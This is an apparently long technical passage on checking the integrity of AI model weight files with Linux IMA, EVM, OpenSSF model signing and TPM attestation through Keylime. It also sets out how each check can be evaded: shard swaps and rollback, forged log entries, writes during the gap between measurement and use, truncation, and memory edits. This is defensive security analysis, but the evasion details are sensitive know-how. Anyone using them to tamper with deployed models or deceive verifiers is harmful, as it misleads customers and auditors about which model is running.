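Signing each release with its own key would make Jain's objection an advantage. Revoking that key would withdraw exactly one model.

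### Metadata and the Extended Verification Module

Anyone can compute a SHA-256 hash, so an attacker who edits a disk while it is detached from the server can alter a shard and store its new hash. The Extended Verification Module (EVM) guards against this with a second attribute, `security.evm`, which covers `security.ima`, the SELinux label, the owner, the permissions and some other metadata. The kernel checks `security.evm` before `security.ima`.

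One of EVM's two kinds of protection is an HMAC, a hash that nobody can compute without a secret key. The kernel holds the key, and the TPM helps protect the stored copy, so the attacker with the detached disk cannot produce a valid HMAC. On a running system, however, the kernel updates the HMAC whenever an authorised process changes the metadata, which is why the IMA documentation describes the HMAC as offline protection only. An HMAC also does not protect against someone restoring an old copy of the entire disk, because every hash and HMAC on that copy is still valid.

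The other kind is a signature over the metadata, which somebody can make on another machine. Its portable form leaves out the inode number, which differs between machines, so a publisher can sign a file once for many servers. A portable signature also satisfies a rule that requires a signed file, even if `security.ima` holds only a hash, because the signature covers that hash.

According to the Linux kernel (2011) documentation, EVM returns "unknown" for every file until an administrator loads its keys and switches it on, and until then appraisal uses only `security.ima`.

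EVM also runs only on files that match an appraisal rule. If the rule selects weight files by SELinux label, an attacker can change a file's label on a detached disk so that the rule no longer matches and EVM never examines the file. A rule based on the file system's identifier has the same weakness, because the identifier is also stored on the disk, where the attacker can rewrite it.

### Properly signed, but the wrong file

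A valid signature shows that the holder of an accepted key approved these bytes at some time, but not that they belong in this file, in this model or on this service. Linux stores a file's name in its directory, and neither IMA nor EVM covers the name. The IMA documentation gives the example of `mv` renamed to `rm`, which still passes appraisal.

If an attacker exchanges the names of weight shards 12 and 13 of one model, the loader will probably stop with an error, because the tensors listed in each safetensors header won't match the index. Swapping shards between versions is more dangerous. Two releases of a model usually have the same architecture, tensor names and shard layout, so an old shard 12 can load into the new model without an error, and its signature is genuine.

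Two signed releases of 96 shards each allow 2^96 mixtures, about 8 × 10^28, and appraisal accepts all of them. The publisher tested two.

Replacing the whole model with an older release is even easier. That release may have a known flaw or lack safety training that the publisher added later, but every file in it still passes the check. A signed adapter or chat template that the operator approved for a different service also passes. Measurement handles these substitutions better because the event log records each file's path as well as its hash.

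### What root can and cannot do

Root cannot forge a signature, and cannot add a key to the `.ima` keyring unless a trusted key has signed it. With Secure Boot on, root cannot turn appraisal off through the boot options, because the kernel ignores every `ima_appraise` setting except `enforce`. Changes merged for Linux 6.6 also require a signed IMA policy when Secure Boot is on.

Without Secure Boot, root can reboot with `ima_appraise=off` on any kernel built with support for that option. If the kernel does not require a signed policy, root can write rules directly to its policy interface, as a 2026 Linux kernel commit describes. If the machine is still using the built-in rules, the new rules replace them.

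The easiest way to evade appraisal is to load another model from a disk that no rule covers, which also evades measurement. An appraisal rule that matches the server's account would catch this, but it would also require a signature on every log, cache and temporary file that the server reads back. Matching by account is workable for measurement, where an unexpected file only adds a line to a log, but with appraisal the server would probably fail to start.

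Root can also swap one signed file for another, and may be able to change the kernel's memory. The IMA documentation lists changing the appraisal flag in memory among the out-of-scope attacks.

Appraisal therefore protects well against corruption, mistakes and anyone who can write to the model directory but is not root. Its protection against root depends on Secure Boot, a signed policy and a kernel without exploitable bugs.

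### Signing a whole model with OpenSSF Model Signing

A publisher cannot easily use kernel signatures on customers' machines, because each customer would need Linux, a file system with extended attributes and the publisher's key on the `.ima` keyring. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a format without these requirements. The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, and works on any operating system because ordinary programs check the signatures.

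OMS makes one signature for the entire model and stores it in a separate file beside the others. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes three layers in that file. The innermost is a manifest, which lists the path and hash of every file, including the shards, index, configuration and tokenizer. An envelope around the manifest holds its signature. The outer layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds what a recipient needs to check the signature.

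A publisher can sign with an ordinary key pair, a company certificate or a key in a hardware device. Another option is Sigstore, a service that saves signers from keeping a long-term key. They log in with an existing account, and the signature is tied to that identity. The recipient then has to state whose signature they expect:

```
model_signing verify <MODEL_PATH> --signature <OMS_SIG_FILE> \
  --identity "<IDENTITY>" --identity_provider "<OIDC_PROVIDER>"
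```

The tool checks the signature on the manifest and then hashes the files, according to the project's description as quoted on Hacker News. An altered shard or an edited index fails. Because the manifest includes paths, an old shard given a new shard's name also fails, whereas IMA appraisal would have accepted it.

Rollback is still possible because a complete older release, with its own signature file, passes under the same identity. To accept only one particular release, an operator also has to record and check the hash of its signature file or manifest.

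There is less evidence of adoption than of support for the standard. Maruseac and colleagues thank contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, but this doesn't show that those companies sign models with the standard. HiddenLayer, a security company that employs one of the specification's authors, says two model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC catalog and Google's Kaggle, are "actively adopting" it.

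Every change to a model also needs a new signature. Spoczynski and Melara point out that fine-tuning, compression and adapters each produce new files that somebody has to hash and sign.

### The interval between checking and loading

The verification tool opens the files, hashes them and exits. The serving program then opens the same paths and reads the files again. If the tool hashes a 1 TB model at 1 GB per second, the serving program reads the first shard almost 17 minutes after the tool did. Anyone who can write to the model directory, or to the shared disk behind it, can replace the shard in that time.

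IMA appraisal leaves much less opportunity for tampering, because the kernel hashes the shard during the same open that gives the server its file handle. Replacing the file at that path afterwards does not affect the handle, though changing the contents of the open file could still affect what the server reads. An operator can also combine the two methods by verifying the publisher's OMS signature once, when installing the model, and then attaching IMA signatures with a local key so that the kernel checks the files again when they are loaded.

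Spoczynski and Melara see the same weakness later, when checked data moves from the processor's memory to the GPU, and they propose hashing the weights on the GPU itself. They say this can already speed up hashing, but tamper-proof verification must wait for hardware that links Intel's confidential virtual machines to the accelerator.

An OMS check also gives an outsider almost no evidence. IMA may log that somebody ran the tool, but it doesn't log which directory the tool checked or what the result was.

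## How a remote party checks the record

In remote attestation, a machine gives another party signed evidence of what it has loaded. That party, the verifier, could be the operator's own monitoring server, a customer or an auditor. The verifier works from the event log and PCR 10.

### Knowing which TPM is answering

A quote helps only if the verifier knows which chip signed it. The TPM signs quotes with an attestation key, which is tied to a second key unique to the chip, the endorsement key. The chip's manufacturer usually supplies a certificate for the endorsement key, so a verifier can tell a real TPM from a software imitation. But *Attestation Security*, from the open-source verifier Keylime (described below), notes that the certificate contains nothing about the computer that holds the chip. The verifier therefore also needs a list matching machines to keys, or an identity certificate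 from the computer's manufacturer. An outsider who has neither can confirm that a genuine TPM signed the quote, but not that the TPM is in the server in question.

In a rented virtual machine, the TPM is usually software that the cloud provider runs. Red Hat's *Ensuring system integrity with Keylime* warns that the results then depend on the integrity of the underlying host.

### One attestation from start to finish

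1. The verifier generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it with a list of the PCRs it wants, here 0 to 10.
2. The TPM hashes the values of those PCRs together and signs the result along with the nonce. This is the quote.
3. The machine returns the quote, the boot log and IMA's event log.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the key it has on file, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
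5. It replays both logs through the extend rule, which gives it expected values for the PCRs. It hashes these together and compares the result with the hash in the quote.
6. It compares the firmware, bootloader and kernel in the boot log with approved versions, and confirms that the first IMA entry matches the boot PCRs.
7. It looks up the hash of each file in its list of reference values.

Without the nonce, a machine that had been tampered with could present a quote it took while it was still clean. One of Keylime's modes had this bug because it used a fixed nonce, according to Miggo's *CVE-2026-6420*.

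The machine keeps opening files during attestation, so the log and the quote rarely reflect the same moment. IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* explains that the kernel adds each entry to the log before it extends the PCR, so a log read after the quote can have extra entries at the end but never lacks one that the quote covers. The verifier replays the log until the result matches the quote and ignores the remaining entries. A substitute shard opened just after the quote will therefore show up only at the next attestation.

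A sensible policy produces about 5,000 entries at boot, and the log can grow to 100,000 over time. The verifier can store the last PCR 10 value it verified and start the next check from there instead of replaying the whole log, because the kernel only adds to the log until a reboot.

The steps after step 6 depend on it. A modified kernel could send the TPM the hash of an approved shard while loading a different one, and steps 5 and 7 would both succeed. Secure Boot does not fully prevent this, because the firmware may accept an old bootloader with a known flaw and a valid signature. Keylime therefore recommends that the verifier compare the bootloader's hash with a list of current versions.

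### A replay with three shards

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a toy rule in place of SHA-256:

```
new PCR = last three digits of (7 × old PCR + entry hash)
```

Suppose a small model has three shards, and the log contains only their entries and IMA's boot entry. This example uses invented entry hashes and assumes the quote shows the value of PCR 10 directly.

| Log entry | Entry hash | Calculation | PCR 10 |
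|---|---|---|---|
| boot entry | 412 | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| shard 1 | 158 | 7 × 412 + 158 = 3042 | 042 |
| shard 2 | 903 | 7 × 42 + 903 = 1197 | 197 |
| shard 3 | 267 | 7 × 197 + 267 = 1646 | 646 |

The TPM did the same sums while the server was opening the files, so the quote also shows 646. The verifier then finds all three file hashes in its list, and the machine passes.

Now the operator replaces shard 2 with a different file, whose entry hash is 530, and reboots. This time the TPM goes from 042 to 7 × 42 + 530 = 824, and then to 7 × 824 + 267 = 6035, which leaves 035. When the verifier asks for evidence, the operator can try several things:

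| What the operator sends | Replay | Quote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true log | 035 | 035 | Match, but shard 2's hash is not in the list |
| The log with shard 2's approved hash written in | 646 | 035 | Mismatch |
| The log without shard 2's line | 561 | 035 | Mismatch |
| A quote and log from before the swap | 646 | 646 | Match, but the nonce is wrong |

The toy rule, unlike SHA-256, would let the operator restore the clean value by extending PCR 10 once more with 401, since 7 × 35 + 401 = 646.

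The verifier must recompute each entry hash from the fields in the log line. If it copied the entry hash from the line instead, an operator could replace the file hash with an approved one, leave the true entry hash in place, and the replay would still match. The verifier must also know how the kernel fills the TPM's SHA-256 registers, because some kernels extend them with a SHA-1 hash padded with zeros.

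### Keylime

Keylime began at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and is now a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes Keylime's four components. An agent on each monitored machine collects quotes and logs, a registrar keeps track of the machines' TPM keys, a verifier checks the quotes and logs, and administrators enrol machines with a command-line tool called the tenant. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes the exchange, which follows the steps above.

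By default, the Keylime verifier requests a quote from each machine every two seconds and retries up to five times if the machine does not respond (Keylime 2026, manual for version 7.14.2). When a check fails, the verifier marks the machine as failed and stops polling it. It can also notify other systems, which can then cut the machine off. For machines that the verifier cannot reach, such as those behind a firewall, Keylime's *Push-Model Attestation* describes an experimental mode in which the agent opens the connection.

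The administrator supplies a runtime policy, which lists the approved hashes for each path. An entry for one shard, with an invented hash, would look like this:

```
"digests": {
  "/srv/models/k3/model-00012-of-00096.safetensors": ["9f2c…31"]
}
```

If the log contains a file that is not in the policy, the verifier reports "not_in_allowlist", as Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* shows.

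Keylime can check weights this way, but only after some configuration. The sample IMA rules in Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* measure programs, libraries and kernel modules, but not ordinary files that a program reads, so a server could load any weights and still pass. The rules also exclude overlayfs, the file system that containers commonly use. A rule for weights added below that exclusion will still miss a model packed inside a container image.

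According to the manual, the default boot policy is "accept-all", so an administrator who doesn't change it has skipped the boot check in step 6.

According to the documentation, the verifier checks that every file in the log is in the policy, but not that every file in the policy is in the log. A server that streams its weights over the network therefore passes unless someone adds a check that every expected file is in the log.

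False alarms are a problem. *PRA-TLS* cites experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating system updates made attestation fail. Weight files change only when the operator installs a new release, so they should cause few false alarms, but the policy also has to cover the surrounding system software. Ruffin and colleagues also found five weaknesses that let attackers evade detection.

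The verifier can have flaws too. In 2026 Red Hat fixed a bug that let one machine take over another's identity by registering under the same identifier (Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:0429* (2026)) and a critical one that let unauthorised users perform administrative operations (Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:2298* (2026)). More importantly for an outsider, if the operator runs the verifier, a customer who is shown a "pass" has only the operator's word for it. The customer has to receive the quote and the logs and check them independently, or trust an auditor who does.

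### What a pass establishes

If the verifier has made every check above, including the boot check, and found the expected IMA policy in the log, the result means that this kernel, under this policy, opened files with these contents at these paths between the machine's last boot and the quote. It also means that the kernel opened no unapproved file covered by the policy in that time.

The TPM does not check which program sends it a hash, so any program with access to the TPM can extend PCR 10 and add a matching line to the log. According to Keylime, nobody can tell such a line from one that IMA wrote, but this should not matter in conventional use, where the aim is to detect modified files. An intruder gains little by adding entries for good files, because the entry for the modified file stays in the log.

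False log entries matter more for weights, because an outsider also wants evidence that the approved model was on the machine. An operator with root access could take the 96 published shard hashes of Kimi K3, extend PCR 10 with the corresponding entries, and present a log that passes verification from a server that never held the model. An unapproved hash in a verified log is therefore strong evidence against the operator, but an approved hash is much weaker evidence in the operator's favour.

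### Opened, but not necessarily served

Even if nobody has forged anything, the log has no link between a file and the answers a server gives. Suppose it lists all the shards of an approved model, A, followed by those of an unapproved model, B. Any of these histories could have produced it:

- The operator switched from A to B, and the server is now running B.
- The operator tried B for an hour and then went back to A.
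- The server has run A throughout, and a backup program read B's files.
- A and B are both in memory, and the server chooses between them for each request.

The log is the same in each case. The order of its entries doesn't help either, because if B's lines come first, the server may have moved on to A and then returned to B. The verifier cannot conclude either that the operator is cheating or that customers are getting A. It can only ask for a reboot with nothing but A on the machine.

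A provider may legitimately keep a large model and a cheaper one on the same machine. If the verifier's reference list includes both, the machine passes, but a customer paying for the large model cannot tell from the result which one is answering. A useful reference list therefore covers only one service.

Wang (2025) reported tests of this limit to the Linux kernel's integrity mailing list. The researchers ran an old, vulnerable version of a program, then updated it and ran the new version. Each run added a log entry under the same path. When they restored the old version and ran it again, no third entry appeared. The tests used programs, but weights files go through the same kernel code, so an operator could bring back a withdrawn model release that was already logged without adding a new entry.

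Wang also described a risk in how Keylime skips files by path. IMA does not log a file again when somebody moves it within a file system. An operator could therefore open a substitute weight shard in a directory that the Keylime policy ignores, then move it over the approved shard that the log already lists. The log would contain the substitute's hash, but on a line that the verifier skips. To prevent this, the verifier should not ignore any files on the disk that holds the weights.

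Zohar replied that developers had discussed making the kernel's "already measured" mark expire after a set time, but that nobody had submitted patches. Expiry would cause a new measurement only when a program next opened the file, and for a terabyte model that would require hashing the whole file again. Expiry would not affect a server that already has the weights in memory.

Even a verifier who knows that the serving program accepts weights only from the measured files cannot rule out that the operator sends a customer's requests to another machine.

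### Reference values when the weights are secret

Anyone can download the shards of an open model and compute the reference values, but only the developer can do this for a secret model, so outsiders have to accept a list of hashes. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) notes that a verifier can then confirm only that something with this hash is running.

If the developer publishes the hashes of the weight files once, customers can check that this month's model is the same as last month's, and that they are all being offered the same one. They cannot check whether the hashes belong to a model with the qualities the developer claims.

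Imamura, who works at the Japanese company Acompany, proposes supplying a certificate of properties instead of a bare reference hash. The developer gives the secret file to an audit program running in hardware that protects its memory and can sign a statement about what ran there. The program hashes the file, runs the tests and produces a signed report containing

```
H(hash of the file, test configuration, results)
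```

The full version also includes hashes of the build settings and of any private supporting material, such as a formal proof. The audit program must be public so that anyone can confirm from the signature that it, not a rigged program, produced the results.

One of Imamura's examples is a secret script on an ordinary Linux server with IMA and a TPM. The verifier replays the log as usual and finds the script's hash. It then checks the certificate's signature, checks that the audit program's hash matches the public release, and checks that the certificate contains the same file hash as the log. If these checks pass, the verifier knows that the script on the server passed the tests, without seeing the script. The server doesn't need the special hardware that the audit used.

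In Imamura's example for secret weights, an open-source inference server runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the results are scores on a prompt-injection benchmark. The scheme works on any file, so it could also certify shards on an IMA host. IMA logs each file separately, so the certificate would have to list every shard and small file, using the log's hash algorithm.

The certificate has limits. A developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises customers to specify in advance which tests they require. A benchmark score doesn't identify a model, so a customer who checks only the score could accept a provider's cheaper model if it had an excellent prompt-injection score and a valid certificate. Whoever holds the audit machine may be able to attack it physically. Imamura cites a demonstration in which researchers extracted signing keys with equipment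 costing under a thousand dollars, and recommends that a neutral third party host the audit.

The prototype does much less than the proposal describes. It checks the syntax of a Python script, runs a security scanner on it and signs the result. Imamura has not yet certified a model's weights this way.

### Testing the checks on a game

Gedela and Yaswanth (2026), in *TPM-Attest*, measured how well these checks detect tampering, using a computer game instead of a model. They wanted to detect cheating without installing a monitoring program in the kernel. Before each session, the player's computer sends a TPM quote and a summary of its IMA log to a server, which decides whether the player may join. They tested it on an ordinary desktop running Ubuntu with Secure Boot on.

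The paper describes a test of 500 scripted sessions with tampering, 100 each with a replaced program, a shortened log, a log with duplicated entries, a reused quote and a software imitation of a TPM. The server rejected all 500. This confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but the 100% rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because each set of 100 repeated the same scripted change and the result hardly depends on chance. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate, and a server that rejected every session would have scored 100% too.

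The second experiment is more informative. Gedela and Yaswanth made six attacks on a running demonstration game:

| Attack | Result | Time to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the game program and restart it | Blocked | 15.0 s |
| Edit the IMA log | Blocked | 15.1 s |
| Send an old quote again | Blocked | 0.1 s |
| Run the game in a virtual machine with an imitation TPM | Blocked | 15.3 s |
| Write to the game's memory with a debugger | Missed | – |
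| Place new code in memory that has no file behind it | Missed | – |

Processing the log, which had about 8,000 entries, took 12.2 of the 15 seconds on the first check. Later checks reuse that work and take about 3 seconds in total.

Gedela and Yaswanth had predicted both misses, because neither attack involved a file. A model server is vulnerable to the same debugger attack. An administrator could let the server open 96 approved shards and then overwrite part of the weights in its memory, and every later quote would still match the log. As a partial defence, they suggest the kernel's lockdown mode, which restricts what root can do to a running system, but they did not test it.

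## How a file can change after it has been measured

An entry in the event log describes a file as it was when Linux hashed it, but the server reads the file later. The time between the two is the measure-to-use gap. If the file changes during this gap, the log still holds the approved hash even though the server loads different contents. This is an instance of a general security problem called time of check to time of use (TOCTOU).

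The time between hashing and use varies across the bytes of a shard. At 1 GB per second, the kernel hashes the first tensor of a 17 GB shard about 17 seconds before the open completes. A loader that copies the shard to a GPU straight away perhaps needs a few more seconds. A server that computes directly from the mapped file, as some machines with shared memory do, keeps reading the file for as long as it runs, so the gap can last for weeks.

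### A formal definition

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, gave the problem a precise form. They were concerned with very small devices, such as sensors with a few kilobytes of memory. Their definition is a game between a verifier and an attacker:

1. The verifier chooses a time t0.
2. The attacker gets full control of the device's software and can make the device produce attestations at will.
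3. At a later time t1, the verifier sends a fresh challenge.
4. The attacker wins by returning a response that the verifier accepts as proof of the expected contents M, although the measured memory differed from M at some time between t0 and t1.

A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible probability of winning. A verifier who wants assurance about the past two hours sets t0 to two hours ago.

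Ordinary attestation of these devices can miss an attack, because an attacker can alter the device, do harm, and restore the original just before the next check. IMA's log is better at catching this, because the entry for an unapproved file stays there until a reboot. But IMA adds entries only when a program opens a file, so it can still miss a change made and undone between two opens.

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon separate their problem from another one, which is whether the contents that a device attested are the contents it executed. For model weights, that other question matters more. It can be written in much the same style. Let F_b(t) be the contents of block b of a weights file at time t. If the kernel hashes the block at time m_b and the server reads it at time r_b, the log is truthful about the model only if

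```
F_b(r_b) = F_b(m_b)   for every block b
```

What the file held at other times makes no difference.

Checking more often gives an attacker less time between checks, but it uses a lot of processor time. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon assume, as an illustration, that an attacker needs a million processor cycles to infect a device, act and clean up. Hashing 4 KB on such a device takes 3.6 million cycles, so keeping the gaps between hashes shorter than the attack would take almost 80% of the device's time. Large weight files have the same problem. A core that continuously hashes a 1 TB model at 1 GB per second checks each block about every 17 minutes, so an attacker who needs an altered block in place for five minutes can often alter and restore it between checks.

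Their own solution is a small piece of hardware that records when the measured memory last changed. Software cannot alter this record, and the attestation covers it. The verifier accepts the device only if the last change came before t0. Linux has no such hardware for files, but it keeps two weaker records in software. It logs when a reader and a writer have the same file open, and it uses a counter to tell whether a file has changed since the last hash.

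### When another program writes to the file

Programs that read, write or map a file normally share one copy of its contents in the page cache. If somebody overwrites part of a shard in place, a server that has mapped the shard gets the new bytes the next time it reads them. Replacing the shard with a new file does not affect that server, and IMA hashes the new file when a program opens it.

Linux guards running programs against in-place writes. According to a comment in Sailer and colleagues' code, the kernel will not execute a file that somebody has open for writing, and will not open a running program's file for writing. Data files have no such protection. For these, IMA records what it calls a violation, of which there are two kinds:

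- **Open writers.** A program opens a measured file for reading while another program has it open for writing. The hash may then cover a mixture of old and new contents.
- **ToMToU**, for time of measure, time of use. A program opens a file for writing while another program, which opened it under a measurement rule, is still reading it. The hash was right when the kernel computed it, but the contents may be about to change.

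A memory mapping counts as reading here, even after the server closes its file handle, because the mapping keeps the file open inside the kernel. Once the server has copied a shard to the GPU and released the mapping, writing to the shard causes no violation and doesn't change the model already on the GPU.

Either violation adds a line like this to the event log:

```
10 0000…00 ima-ng sha256:0000…00 /srv/models/k3/model-00012-of-00096.safetensors
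```

Both hashes in a violation's log line are zeros. The line does not show which kind of violation occurred, who opened the file, or whether they changed anything. The kind appears only in the ordinary audit log, as the cause "open_writers" or "ToMToU" of an event named "invalid_pcr". That name reflects what happens in the TPM, where the kernel extends PCR 10 with a value of all one bits although the log shows zeros. A verifier has to make the same substitution when it replays the log, or its result will not match the quote.

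Under a measurement rule, IMA records the overlap between a reader and a writer but lets both opens succeed. The kernel then hashes the file as usual, so the log contains a line of zeros followed by a line with a real hash, which may well be the approved one. If an administrator opens shard 12 for writing, waits for the server to open it, and then changes a layer, the log contains the approved hash while the page cache holds the altered layer. The line of zeros is the only trace, and a verifier that skips such lines as noise would pass this machine.

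An appraisal rule that covers writing would prevent writes to a signed shard. Mounting the weights disk read-only also stops everyone except root, who can remount it as writable.

Some violations have innocent causes. A download or synchronisation tool may still hold the last shard open when the server starts, or a maintenance script may open files read-write when it only needs to read them. The verifier can't distinguish these cases from an attack, and the violation stays in the log until the machine reboots. To avoid such violations, operators have to finish all writing before they start the server.

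### What the violation record misses

Repeated violations used to fill the log. The kernel drops other duplicate entries but not duplicate violations, so a file that one program kept open for writing while many others read it could add a line each time it was opened. Recent kernels limit this. Sailer and colleagues' current code records one open-writers violation per file, then no more until the last writer has closed it. A ToMToU violation clears a flag that only another measured read can set again, so later opens for writing add no more lines until then. If eight worker processes open shard 12 and a tool then opens it for writing a hundred times, the log gains one line.

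One line can represent several overlaps, so the number of violations recorded is almost meaningless. An attacker who provokes a harmless violation early, and has it accepted as harmless, may then be able to make the malicious write without adding another line.

The kernel can also miss a change because of how it classifies opens. It checks for other writers only when a program opens a file purely for reading, and the reader count it uses to detect ToMToU excludes programs that opened the file for both reading and writing. Going by the code, a server that opens its shards in read-write mode will trigger neither violation when somebody else writes to them. The log would show only the approved hashes. A malicious operator could choose this mode on purpose, and a carelessly written loader could use it by accident.

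The other weakness is that a program can keep the file open for writing after IMA has measured it. IMA checks whether a file has changed only when the last program that had it open for writing closes it. Until then, IMA keeps its earlier result and does not rehash the shard when a second server opens it.

### How the kernel detects a change

When the last writer closes a file, the kernel compares version numbers to check whether the stored measurement is still valid, because hashing the file again could take minutes. Many file systems keep a counter for each file, called `i_version`, and increase it when the file changes. IMA records the counter before it starts hashing, so a write during the hash also counts as a change. If the counter has changed, IMA clears its "already measured" mark, and the next open triggers a new hash. If the contents are different, the new hash is too, and IMA adds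 a second log entry for the same path.

The shard is hashed again only when it is next opened. A server that mapped the shard before the write keeps reading the altered bytes, and the violation line is the only sign of this.

For years this mechanism failed silently on some file systems. In July 2017, Layton (2017), in *[PATCH] integrity* warned that many file systems did not raise the counter properly, or at all. According to Hauer (2017), in *[PATCH] ima*, IMA measured a file only once on file systems without the counter and missed any later changes. Hauer's patch made the kernel assume that a file has changed whenever it cannot tell. A wrong assumption then only wastes time, whereas the old behavior could leave an altered file unmeasured.

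Until August 2026, IMA could miss changes made by truncation, which cuts or extends a file to a given length. A program can truncate a file by its path without opening it, so no writer closes the file and IMA's comparison does not run. An attacker could cut a shard to half its length and then extend it to the old length, leaving the second half full of zeros. The safetensors header at the start would be intact and the total length would be right, so a loader would accept the file and load layers in which every parameter is zero. A fix by Zohar, included in *Merge tag 'integrity-v7.2-rc7'*, clears IMA's mark as soon as a program requests truncation.

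### Needless hashing on XFS

Assuming a change when in doubt has a drawback, which appeared on XFS, a file system common on large servers. In 2023 IMA stopped reading the counter directly and began using a "change cookie" supplied by the file system, which is usually the same number. Linux 6.13 then moved XFS to a new kind of timestamp, and XFS stopped supplying the cookie.

Lawler (2025), in *[PATCH RFC] ima*, reported the consequence in December 2025 for the internet company Cloudflare. Its clearest form involves overlayfs with XFS as the layer underneath:

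1. A program opens a file through overlayfs, and IMA hashes it.
2. IMA asks XFS for a change cookie to store with the result. XFS supplies none, so IMA stores zero.
3. At the next open, IMA compares the stored zero with the actual counter of the underlying XFS file, which is not zero.
4. IMA concludes that the file has changed and hashes it again.

This happens at every open, even if nobody has touched the file. Cloudflare's test ran one small program three times from such a stack and counted the audit messages. A correct kernel produces one message for all three runs. Lawler (2026), in *[PATCH v3] ima*, added that with XFS in both layers, an action on either layer forces a new evaluation.

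Lawler and Zohar disagreed about whether XFS on its own has the problem. Lawler repeatedly opened a file on a plain XFS disk for reading and writing and saw only one audit entry until the file changed. Zohar suspected that the test kernel already contained part of the fix. The kernel code supports Zohar, because without a cookie the kernel clears the mark whenever the last writer closes a file, even if the file hasn't changed. A shard that programs only read would be unaffected on plain XFS.

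Lawler proposed falling back on the file's change time (ctime) when the cookie is missing. The first version combined its seconds and nanoseconds into one number with an exclusive-or. Roberto Sassu, another IMA developer, objected that two different times could then produce the same number. For example, 5 seconds and 3 nanoseconds gives the same result as 6 seconds and 0 nanoseconds. Lawler (2026), in *[PATCH v6 3/3] ima*, stored the full time in nanoseconds instead.

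Few of the kernel's more than 50 file systems have a real change cookie, according to Layton (2026), in *[PATCH] ima*. Most do provide a ctime, which used to be too coarse to catch changes in quick succession, but the new timestamps fixed that. Layton supported using the cookie with ctime as a fallback, calling it the best available method for the foreseeable future.

Zohar, the maintainer, objected to part of Cloudflare's description because reading the counter directly still worked on local file systems, and asked Lawler to rebuild the change on top of Zohar's new patch. With that patch, the kernel uses the cookie if there is one, then the counter, and assumes a change only if the file system supports neither. Zohar included the patch in the pull request for Linux 7.1 in April 2026. Lawler's ctime version is not in that request or in the list of changes that Zohar sent for Linux 7.2 in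 June.

The merged fix may not remove all the needless hashing. Layton mentions that the XFS counter also changes when the file's last access time is updated, so reading a shard can make it look altered. If that is so, a model on overlayfs over XFS would still occasionally be hashed again. Mounting the disk with the `noatime` option, which stops Linux from updating access times, should prevent this.

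### What re-hashing means for a 500 GB model

An unnecessary hash takes a fraction of a second for a small program, but for a 500 GB model it takes 8 minutes and 20 seconds on one core at 1 GB per second, or about 25 minutes at the slower speed implied by Spoczynski and Melara's figure.

On an affected kernel, hashing time grows with the number of opens, as it does on FUSE mounts. If eight worker processes each open every shard of a model packed into a container image on an XFS disk, the kernel hashes 4 TB instead of 500 GB, which takes 67 minutes of processor time at 1 GB per second. Workers hashing different shards in parallel could bring the wait closer to ten minutes, but only if the shards stay in the page cache.

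The operator would have trouble finding the cause because the kernel drops the duplicate entries, so the event log looks the same as it does after a single measurement. Cloudflare's test relied on audit messages for this reason.

Sharding reduces rehashing when a file's contents have actually changed. A SHA-256 hash can't be updated after a change in the middle of a file, so changing one byte of a 500 GB file would require hashing all of it again. With 17 GB shards, the kernel has to rehash only the changed shard, which takes 17 seconds.

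### When the storage returns different data

The mechanisms described so far depend on the kernel detecting writes to a file. But a disk can return different data on a second read without any write, as the malicious virtual disk that Bohling and colleagues built in 2020 did. No program opens the file for writing, the version counter doesn't change, and neither violation occurs.

Bohling and colleagues ran IMA in enforce mode on a virtual machine with 512 MiB of memory and attached the malicious disk as a second drive. The test program contained a large array of zeros and reported any entry that was no longer zero. From the second read on, the disk replaced the array with other values. As a control, they put an altered program on an ordinary disk, and IMA blocked it from running.

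The first attempt failed. A 1 MiB program that checked its array immediately after starting found only zeros. Hashing had left the program's contents in the page cache, so Linux did not read the disk again.

A program larger than the machine's memory gave the opposite result. The paper's text gives its size as 768 MiB, but the page counts correspond to 786 MiB. IMA approved the program, but 201,202 of its 201,216 memory pages ended up altered. Only the first 13 pages and the last one had stayed in memory since hashing. The attack worked when the array was in the program's code section, but the program crashed at startup when an array that large was in the data section.

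The next experiment used files that fit in memory. The program slept for two minutes after starting while another program took up memory, forcing Linux to discard cached contents. For arrays in the code section, the table shows the average share of the array that was altered. The paper reports 20 runs per setting in one place and 50 in another.

| Size of test program | 1 MiB taken by the other program | 128 MiB taken | 256 MiB taken | 384 MiB taken |
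|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MiB | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| 64 MiB | 0% | 0.6% | 64% | 100% |
| 256 MiB | 12% | 48% | 84% | 100% |
| 384 MiB | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

The most informative result is in the bottom row, where a 384 MiB program takes up three quarters of the machine's memory, yet almost all of it came from the second, altered read even when the other program used almost no memory. The operating system needs memory too, so the result depends on how much memory is free.

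The last experiment ran a 1 MiB program twice, with the page cache cleared by hand between the runs. IMA still had the file marked as checked, so it did not hash it again. Linux read the program from the disk for the second run, and the whole array was altered. This did not require a memory shortage, only that the cached copy disappear between the two runs.

### Why large weights files meet the same condition

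Bohling and colleagues tested programs, not weights, and doubted that anybody would run a program bigger than the machine's memory. They expected the attack to matter mainly for small industrial controllers. Their doubt about size doesn't carry over to weight files, because files of hundreds of gigabytes are normal on a model server. What follows is inferred from their results and from how Linux caches files.

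Suppose a server has 340 GB of free memory and loads a 500 GB model split into 30 shards. Only 20 shards fit in memory at once. The order in which the loader measures and loads the shards determines whether it has to read any of them from disk again after measuring them, when the disk could return different data.

A loader that opens one shard, copies it to the GPUs and then opens the next is fairly safe. After the kernel hashes a 17 GB shard, the data is still in the page cache when the loader reads it, so the kernel reads each shard from disk only once.

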